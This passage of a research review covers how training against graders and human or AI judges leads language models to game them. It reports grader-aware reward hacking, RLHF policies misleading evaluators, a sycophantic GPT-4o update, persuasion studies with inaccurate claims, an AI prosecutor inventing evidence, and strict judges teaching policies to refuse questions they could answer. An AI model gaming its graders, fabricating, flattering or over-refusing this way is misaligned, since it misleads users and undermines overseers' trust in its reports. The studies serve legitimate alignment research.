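- Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one.
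- In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity found that it represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from tasks that were not. Unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

The Fable 5 result is the best evidence among these that a trained model uses an internal model of its judge, because the researchers altered something inside the network and saw the behaviour change. Here too, the judge was an automated grader.

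Written reasoning is weaker evidence, partly because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues gave two o3 checkpoints tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The models mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Counting mentions alone would also have missed a difference between the checkpoints. They mentioned graders about equally often, but in the promise experiment the late one was far more sensitive to what the grader rewarded.

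A model can also think about its grader and then do something else, or give a reason that did not produce the action. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of the small model gpt-oss-20b to follow a list of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for breaking that rule whenever a harmful request was written as a mathematics problem. After this training, all the models gave harmful answers about equally often. But an AI judge found that before 92% of their harmful answers, the rule-trained models argued that their rules did not apply. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers.

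The same reward produced the same behaviour with very different explanations. The rule-trained models may have needed an excuse that the original model didn't, or they may have learned the behaviour first and produced excuses because their rules called for one. We can't tell which from their written reasoning. Williams and colleagues found something similar in policies they trained on user ratings. Some of the reasoning looked like a plan to manipulate the user but, most strikingly, the reasoning justified whatever training had rewarded.

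Carroll was asked in his talk whether a separate model could find gameable users and exclude their ratings. He said that the policy's reasoning sometimes included the traits that made users gameable. The policy had therefore picked up some information about its judges that it could put into words. To show that it used this information, the researchers would have to change the policy's belief about a user and check whether its advice also changed, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders.

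### From graders to people

The judges in these experiments were language models that played users, automated graders or fictional descriptions of graders, so the results are weak evidence of how often training on people's ratings produces such behaviour. They are stronger evidence that it can, because the training algorithm receives only the rating and not the identity of whoever gave it. If two groups of people rewarded different answers as consistently as the simulated users did, and the prompt showed which group a person belonged to, KTO would teach the policy to treat them differently in the same way.

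People are probably much less consistent. In Sharma and colleagues' study, no single feature of an answer had a large effect on crowdworkers' choices. Few facts about a real user are 60 times as common among people who reward bad advice as among everyone else. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation with someone might come closer to that ratio by combining many weak cues.

Williams and colleagues point out that a policy trained on paid annotators' ratings normally has no information about which annotator will rate an answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. The exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves and reveal something about who they are. The evidence on targeting therefore applies poorly to most annotation, though a policy can still learn habits that exploit errors most annotators share.

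The o3 results are harder to apply to training on human judgement. Programming tasks often show what the grader will check, for example by including tests that the program must pass, whereas a request for advice gives few hints about how anyone will score the reply. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on the setting, so the same model might think about graders while programming but simply try to satisfy the user in a chat. Their experiments also set the grader against other authorities, including users, and the late checkpoints favoured the grader over users more than the early ones did. No human rater supplied the reward, so the experiments can't show whether a model would be as sensitive to a person in that role.

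Ordinary RLHF falls somewhere in between, because the reward model is as consistent as the graders in these experiments. A policy that learns to predict the reward model also learns to predict the human errors that model has copied. But the policy can't learn much about any one rater's mistakes, because the reward model has blended them with everyone else's.

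## Experiments with human judges

Few experiments have measured how training a model changes people's judgements of its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two tasks with known correct answers. People then spent about 150 hours evaluating answers produced before and after training. They approved more of the answers produced after training, but hardly any more of those answers were correct. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and other researchers have since disputed how far its findings apply to ordinary RLHF.

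### Reading and programming against the clock

For the reading task, a policy answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. The researchers cut the four answer options to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose one and argue for it. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. For the programming task, the policy wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as right only if it passed all of its problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

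Both policies were small, with 7 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate good answers and then trained with PPO on one of three rewards:

- For reading, one reward model imitated people who had judged arguments for right and wrong answers in an earlier study.
- Another reward model for reading learned from about 39,000 Chatbot Arena votes.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't.

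The programming rule was meant to stand in for people. In a pilot study, programmers had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63). The correlation between the gold labels and people's verdicts was only 0.49, so people's verdicts followed the easy tests more closely than they followed the truth.

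The people who evaluated the trained models had not provided any of the reward used in training. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer. They could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and most people would need around 15 minutes to read it. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

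| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They also seem to have accepted fewer right answers. If about half the answers were wrong, a rise of 24 points in the false-positive rate should have raised approval by about 12 points, but it rose by only 6. (This is a rough calculation, because the two figures cover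 different sets of questions.)

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so unusually gullible evaluators don't explain the results. Carelessness doesn't explain them either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on answers to the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

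When Wen and colleagues trained policies with the gold labels as the reward, correctness improved and the false-positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, these policies often argued so badly that evaluators said they were unsure. Whether reinforcement learning made wrong answers this convincing therefore depended on what it rewarded.

### How the wrong answers convinced people

The reading policy invented evidence before and after training, but became better at it. One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. Before training, the policy defended the wrong option with a vague argument about publishers' costs. After training, it defended the same option with invented quotations that gave economic benefits in billions of dollars. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

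Training also made the arguments more consistent. The untrained policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. The trained policy kept to one option. It still made reasoning errors, such as mistaking a cause for an effect, but these were harder to spot.

The trained programming policy wrote incorrect programs that could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator tried. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained policy's program looked better because its mistakes were outside the simple cases that people check.

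The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on testing it, and this policy's programs did well in tests.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict people's tests. A fixed habit of handling simple inputs correctly would also explain this result, because the policy would then pass simple tests whoever wrote them. The policy had no information about who would evaluate its work, and the researchers didn't vary the evaluators to see whether it adapted.

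They also tried to detect wrong answers from the policy's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on the RLHF policy it did little better than chance. Perhaps there was nothing to detect, since a policy that produces a convincing wrong answer because it can't find the right one may have no internal sign that the answer is wrong.

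### The policy had not seen the whole story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR's blog track, report serious problems with the reading experiment. They had planned to build on it and first ran its code with the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's starting policy chose B for 88.5% of questions.

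The code turned out to cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question. It answered no for 86–88% of questions. Given the full story, GPT-4o chose the right answer 92–95% of the time, so it understood the task well. However, a shortened story passed only if it settled the question unambiguously, so some that failed may still have contained useful hints.

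The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument. Without any of the story, they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the policy was given part of it. A reader could easily mistake the omission for shorthand.

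A policy in this position has little chance of earning reward by being right, so optimisation mostly makes it more persuasive, as in the bell-curve example where quality varies little.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the experiment by giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not take in texts that long. They also had the policy give its reasons before its answer, and rewrote the prompts to say that a checker would mark which quotations really came from the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

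In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the stories. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts must have made that difference, and the researchers did not test them separately.

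### The reply and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models had limited information by design. A person with a few minutes can't check a long article either, and the judges in the earlier study that supplied the judged arguments did not have the full text of the story. Wen and colleagues added that common training software shortens long texts, and that they had neither instructed the policy to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

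The reply is reasonable for the reward model, because developers often train on verdicts from people who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer. But a hurried person with the passage at hand can still look up a quotation, and the judges in the earlier study had help such as a tool that verified quotations. The reward models had neither the passage nor such help. The reply is weaker for the policy's shortened stories, because a judge's lack of time is no reason to withhold the facts from the model that has to answer.

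In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues retrained only the reading policy, and only with the Chatbot Arena reward. Each run needed eight large graphics processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget. The repaired policy still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody knows how convincing those wrong answers were, because the team did not ask people to evaluate the new answers.

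Accuracy and persuasiveness could have risen together. If the false-positive rate had still gone from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment with this reward, wrong answers that people accepted would have fallen from 24% of all answers to 20%, because the policy made fewer mistakes. People would have been misled slightly less often, but the remaining mistakes would have been much harder to catch.

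The programming result is more convincing, though it has a similar weakness. The experiment's code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected roughly a third of them, and limited programs to the same length. The length limit may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read. But most of the problems were complete, so missing information is less likely to explain the whole effect. The reward was narrow, since a developer who had 34 tests for a problem would not normally train on only the two easiest. The experiment is more relevant to work that lacks thorough tests, where people check only a few simple cases.

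Nobody has disputed the measurements of human verdicts. People accepted many more of the policy's wrong answers after it was trained, and the policy learned to produce those answers from rewards that imitated human judgement, without any instruction to mislead. This is good evidence that judge hacking can carry over from a stand-in to real people when the policy can't do the task or the reward can't detect success, but poor evidence that it does so when the policy could get more reward by being right.

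Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has affected real products trained on users' ratings. One of them, Carroll, also worked on the experiments in which a chatbot learned to exploit simulated users. The three critics doubt how much that incentive matters in standard RLHF with paid annotators.

### Selecting replies that change people's minds

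Researchers have also openly set out to make models persuasive, optimising them for a measured effect on people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

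The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, they used this reward model for best-of-$n$ selection among 12 to 20 possible replies. This is light optimisation, with a drift of only about 1.6 to 2 per reply.

| What the researchers did to openly available Llama models | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
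|---|---|---|
| Selected replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Trained them to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |

Selecting replies with a reward model made a small Llama model about 50% more persuasive, raising its effect from roughly 6 points to 9 and matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Models that companies had already trained heavily gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

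Selection reduced accuracy only slightly, and the differences between finished products were larger. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published how it trained the two versions, so this comparison can't show whether training for approval caused either change.

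The most persuasive set-ups worked by making many claims. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive, models made 22.1 checkable claims on average, compared with 5.6 across the whole study, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% overall. An AI model did the fact-checking, and its accuracy ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (a correlation of 0.84).

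False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The study still supports the second premise when people supply the reward, because selecting for their reactions reduced accuracy even though no one had asked for falsehoods.

The study offers less support for the third premise. The researchers gave some models each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. This raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, and by less than one point with every method. A model that adapted to its audience therefore had little advantage over one that gave everyone many facts. Adapting may matter more in training on approval, where, for example, a judge who disagrees with the user's politics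 might reward quite different answers.

### AI against expert persuaders

The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, later updated) compares AI models with people who persuade professionally or as a sport. The researchers ran nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Most of the conversations were about ten UK policies.

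| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best crowdworkers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had voted on which policies to argue about and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind and what the AI would have written instead. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI. They matched it only when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' and at the same slow pace.

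The slower AI also made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation compared with 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages are not many, and the groups differed in other ways, but data from individual conversations are consistent with this pattern. Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

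This is some of the clearest evidence from experiments with people for the first premise. Making many factual claims persuades listeners, who can't easily tell during a conversation which claims are false. The models exploited this to different degrees. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

In a separate experiment, persuasion also affected what people did with money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised them by 6.6 pence. This is some evidence against the view that people resist manipulation once they have something to lose, although £1 is very little and giving to a charity is not a mistake.

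When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. This fading would not affect training on approval, because the reward depends only on the judge's immediate verdict.

In both studies, the researchers asked the models to persuade. The results show what people respond to and how easily a model can supply it. They don't show whether a model picks up the same methods when its developers want only helpful answers, because neither study trained a model on ratings of helpfulness.

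### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained about its flattery. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. According to the second, the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

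The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers and had probably made the sycophancy worse.

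OpenAI's usual evaluations had looked good before the release. It had also compared a small number of users who had the update with users who had the old version, and those with the update seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI relied on the favourable results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

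The judges here were real users, and OpenAI had not set out to make the model flatter them. That makes the case more relevant to ordinary training than the persuasion experiments. But it is much weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and did not report results for a version trained without the new reward. It also had no gold labels for users' conversations, so its accounts can't show how often the update led people to accept something false.

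People noticed the problem within days, although it had not shown up in the earlier user tests. A single agreeable answer can seem merely friendly, and the pattern may become obvious only after many such answers, or when users compare conversations in public. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

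*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes an AISI experiment that tested how far people's first impressions of AI models can differ from later ones. In the experiment, 3,500 people talked to AI models over a month. The researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to vary how strongly the models encouraged people to treat them as companions. Over time, people sought more conversations with the models but enjoyed them less. Emotional conversations improved people's mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

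Gausen warns that training on short-term preferences may therefore select for behaviour that seems good at first but harms people later. The experiment did not train models on the participants' ratings, so it can't show how strongly training would favour such behaviour. But it means that a developer could collect honest ratings from careful users and still miss the harm, because the users would not know about it yet.

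## Learning to avoid what judges object to

ChatGPT's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days and complained about it. Judges who notice flattery or other persuasive tactics in an answer may rate it lower, so training can discourage persuasion as well as encourage it. How well this protects judges depends on how often they notice and on what the model learns from their objections.

### What a penalty removes

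Suppose a persuasive tactic raises an answer's reward by 0.3 if the judge doesn't notice it and lowers the reward by 1 if she does. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If she notices it with probability $q$, its average effect on the reward is

$$0.3(1-q) - q$$

A judge usually notices open flattery but rarely notices selective omission, which means leaving out facts that count against the answer. To notice it, she would have to know the missing facts herself.

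| Tactic | How often she notices | Average effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | 80% | 0.06 − 0.80 = −0.74 |
| Selective omission | 10% | 0.27 − 0.10 = +0.17 |

By the formula for reweighting, training at $\lambda = 5$ makes flattering answers about forty times rarer relative to plain ones, and answers with omissions 2.3 times more common. The judge now sees less manipulation and may conclude that the policy has become more honest. Training still rewards any tactic that she notices less than 23% of the time.

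The judge could raise the penalty for a tactic she notices from 1 to 2.7. Omission would then only break even, because she notices it 10% of the time and the average penalty of 0.27 cancels its gain. But if she also wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, they lose 0.135 on average, so omission still scores higher than honesty. Honesty scores higher only once the penalty exceeds 5.4, the point at which both lose 0.27 on average. If she flagged honest answers as often as omissions, no penalty would be large enough to make honesty score higher.

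False accusations also shape what the policy learns. Raters tend to mark down answers that admit doubt. If the false accusations fall mostly on those answers, a heavy penalty will also teach the policy to stop admitting doubt.

### Whether people object

The example assumes that a judge who notices persuasion dislikes it. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) gives reasons why users might like or dislike a chatbot that adapts its opinions to theirs. People who feel that someone is trying to influence them often push back to restore their sense of control, which psychologists call reactance. A chatbot that agrees with them may provoke less reactance than one that keeps its own opinions. But users may also find the agreement insincere and trust the chatbot less. These are hypotheses, but other experiments suggest that people often like such agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions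 and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally, regardless of the scenario or their own traits.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants asked an AI for advice about a conflict with another person. Some saw no label. Others saw a label disclosing that they were talking to an AI, that the AI was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and what effect this could have. The more explicit labels removed the extra trust and perceived quality that sycophancy had produced, but the advice still influenced people.

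Labels like these might make annotators reward flattery less, but nobody in the experiment trained a model on the ratings. The result also means a judge can mark an answer down for flattery and still believe it.

### Must a policy represent what it avoids?

One argument is that penalizing manipulation makes matters worse. To avoid everything that makes a judge suspicious, a model has to learn what those things are, so training it not to manipulate people would teach it how they detect manipulation.

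The more selectively a policy avoids what judges object to, the more information it needs. If it loses reward for opening replies with "What a brilliant question!", training can make those words less likely in every context, which requires no concept of flattery and no information about the judge.

A policy that avoids flattery in any wording but still praises good work must be able to tell flattery from deserved praise. A policy that flatters only the judges who won't notice must also be able to tell those judges from the others, either by learned cues or with a model of the judge. The disappearance of a tactic is therefore weak evidence that a policy has a model of its judge.

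The tourist comparison fails in one way. A penalty can only act on answers the policy gives, so the policy must have been able to produce the tactic before it was penalized. Training might erase that ability or merely stop the policy from using it.

Three papers from 2026 suggest that much of what training suppresses can remain in a model, though none trained a model with a judge's penalties. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a small artificial network in which training suppressed one output by pushing its signal below the threshold at which a unit responds. Restoring a single number from an earlier version of the network brought back part of the signal. The same repair could fail when the rest of the network was also free to change. The paper does not claim that language models work this way.

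The models in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) first learned a set of rules and then trained on data that used only half of them. They quickly stopped using the other half, but their internal representations changed much more slowly. The slow change continued at the same pace even when the researchers stopped the training from making rare outputs even rarer. So suppressed knowledge may eventually fade for reasons unrelated to the suppression.

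*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) is about instructions rather than training. Models told not to mention a concept usually obeyed, but researchers could often still recover the concept from the models' internal activity, even when the instruction had described it only indirectly. A model may need to keep the concept active to check its words against it. The finding may not apply to training, because the instruction puts the concept in the prompt, while a model that has learned from penalties gets no such reminder. The models' answers also drifted towards closely related ideas, somewhat as the simulated booking assistant began discouraging users once vetoes had stopped it from lying to them.

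### Eleven rejected answers

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested directly what a policy learns from a judge's objections, using language models as the judges. They trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the judge was more likely than not to accept. They trained each policy on 750 questions, with a penalty for drift, and then tested it on new ones.

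Most of the judges were about the same size as the policies. They saw the question and the policy's answer, but not the correct one, and estimated the probability that the policy's answer was right. When they accepted every answer they scored above 50%, they accepted many mistakes, and the policies learned to answer almost every question. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At that threshold, the judge rejected many answers it had scored above 50%. For example, Qwen3.5-9B gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was above 98%.

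Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those correct answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals that it had known beforehand, none of which had appeared in training. It no longer gave Vienna as the capital of Austria-Hungary or Belgrade as the capital of Yugoslavia. It refused to answer for only 1% of present-day countries.

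When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about, so it still knew nearly all of them. The judge treated a former state in the question as a warning sign, which was misleading, and the policy had learned to avoid answering such questions.

To check that those few verdicts were the cause, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers about former states.

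| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Known former-state capitals Llama then refused | Known former-state capitals the Qwen policy then refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages two runs, which sometimes differed widely (9% and 54% for Llama with no rejections). A second test used verdicts from a more lenient judge, which accepted as many answers as the true answer key did. Rejecting all twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. Each figure in this test averages three runs, which agreed fairly well.

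The policies also learned to refuse most questions on some topics and few on others, even though the judges' rejection rates differed less. One judge, OLMo-2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama policy trained on its judgements refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

### Strictness, votes and hidden losses

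A stricter judge faces the same trade-off as the judge who raises her penalty. The figures below are for Llama on one set of questions.

| Source of the reward | Wrong answers per 100 new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| True answer key | 11 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge | 12 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, bar at 50% | 18 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the answer key | 6 | 42% |
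| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | under 1 | 98% |
| Majority vote of five judges, accepting 35% | under 1 | 95% |
| The policy's own most common earlier answer | 7 | 11% |

The five-judge vote failed because the judges doubted the same things. When one judge rejected a right answer from this set, at least two of three others usually rejected it too, and the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. As with the 101 people who all fall for a confident tone, adding judges helps only if they make different errors.

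The usual statistics did not reveal the loss either. Policies trained by strict judges and policies trained on the answer key plus random rejections both refused about 26 questions in every 100 that they could have answered, but the strict judges had concentrated the refusals on particular kinds of question. The problem extended beyond capitals to questions asking which country a place is in. Of those that Llama had been sure of and got right, it refused 83% after training with strict judges and 3% after training with the answer key.

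For the last row of the table, the researchers used no judge. They drew 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 agreed, and otherwise rewarded "I don't know". Averaged over both policies and three sets of questions, this worked about as well as using the answer key. It did worse where a policy was confident and wrong, so choosing the cutoff requires some questions with known answers.

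### What carried over to new questions

Much of what the policies learned from their judges did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on its judgements 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the policy had learned which mistakes that judge would accept. On new questions the difference was only 3 points. In another test, an artificial grader accepted 35% of possible wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary code. The policies memorised which ones it accepted, so it accepted at least 83% of their mistakes on training questions but about 35% on new questions, the rate expected by chance.

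Correct verdicts had little effect on new questions either. Training with the answer key or a judge that knew more corrected only about one extra answer per hundred.

Changes in the form of answers did carry over to new questions. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers in all eight runs. When trained with the OLMo judge, Llama began to write full sentences on one set of questions, and it correctly answered about a third of those it used to get wrong. So learning the form a judge rewards can also make a policy more accurate.

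According to Yue and Vance, what a policy learns from one question carries over to others when it depends on something the policy can detect in a new question or in its own answer. If a judge favours a confident tone, for example, the policy can learn to use that tone in any answer, whereas it learns only a single false date from a judge who accepts one.

The evidence comes from short factual questions and fairly small policies. The researchers tried to extend it to open-ended requests, but the judges' wrong rejections there did not cluster in particular categories, so they had no pattern to test. Some runs also lost knowledge under other conditions. Four runs of the Qwen policy ended up answering "I don't know" to everything, and when forced to answer, they were right 4% of the time, down from 26% before training. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no drift penalty, accuracy fell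 by half.

Applying these results to persuasion is an analogy. If the analogy holds, a few objections to flattery would make a policy give up every recognisable kind, including some that its judges would have missed. That would be a better outcome than in the worked example, where only the tactics that judges notice often enough disappear. But the policy would probably also give up some deserved praise, and it would still be able to flatter.

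But the analogy has weak points. Llama could always fall back on one safe phrase, whereas a policy that gives up flattery has to win approval some other way and may find another tactic. Blocking three words was enough to bring the capitals back, but there is no single phrase that keeps a model from manipulating. Yue and Vance also varied the questions, not the judge, so their results don't show a policy avoiding something only when it faces a particular judge.

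### Rewarding a change of mind

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion itself, again with an AI model as the judge. The policy played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence against which the researchers could check the policy's claims. The policy argued for conviction over three rounds, and an AI juror estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The juror was either neutral, starting at 50%, or stubborn, starting at 10% with instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

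With the stubborn juror, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for a policy with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Fabricated claims went from about one per game to more than six. After training, the smaller policy invented evidence in nearly all of its games against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% against the neutral one.

The juror was hard to convince, but this did not protect it, because it had no way to check anything. It couldn't see the list of evidence and was told that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Fabrication therefore carried almost no risk of a penalty. The policy was instructed to be honest, but its reward did not depend on honesty.

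In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% after the first round and complained that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the second round, the trained policy produced a handwritten confession and surveillance footage from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the footage could not have existed, because the court records end in 1913. The policy used the juror's objection to decide what to invent, so it didn't need to know anything about the juror in advance.

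### Whether the policy recognised its inventions

Wei and colleagues tested whether a policy that invents evidence, such as a confession, can still identify it as invented. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the policies, at each stage, whether the claims were facts about the case. They asked either in a new conversation or mid-trial, just before the point where the policy had made the claim.

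Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, so the policies had begun to fabricate more blatantly. But the later policies were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications. All the policies made more mistakes when asked during the trial than outside it. The researchers conclude that some fabrications were deception and others were errors that the policy failed to recognise. A true-or-false question only tests what the policy recognises when asked, and it may process the same claim differently while writing a speech.

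The researchers also trained policies to recognise fabrications while still rewarding them for persuasion. The policies learned to do so almost perfectly but used forbidden tactics about as often as policies without this training. Penalties reduced forbidden tactics without significantly improving the policies' ability to recognise fabrications. These results count against the claim that a policy must get better at identifying what it avoids, but they aren't conclusive, because a network can use a distinction that doesn't show up in its answers to questions about it.

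### Guidance, demonstrations and penalties

The researchers counted eleven tactics as misaligned. Some distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence or misrepresenting real evidence. Others pressure the juror, for instance by dictating what it should believe or misstating the burden of proof.

*Guidance* meant defining all eleven tactics in the prompt and forbidding them, while also including 31 permitted tactics. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced forbidden tactics by 6% in the smaller policy and 14% in the larger one. With *clean demonstrations*, the policy learned to imitate example speeches that contained no forbidden tactics. When combined with guidance, training on speeches by the original policy reduced forbidden tactics by 19% in the smaller policy and 27% in the larger one, while training on speeches by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini reduced them by 45% and 16%.

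Once the researchers rewarded only the juror's change of mind, most of this improvement wore off, but the policies that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In one trial, a policy with guidance wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then presented the juror with a letter that did not exist.

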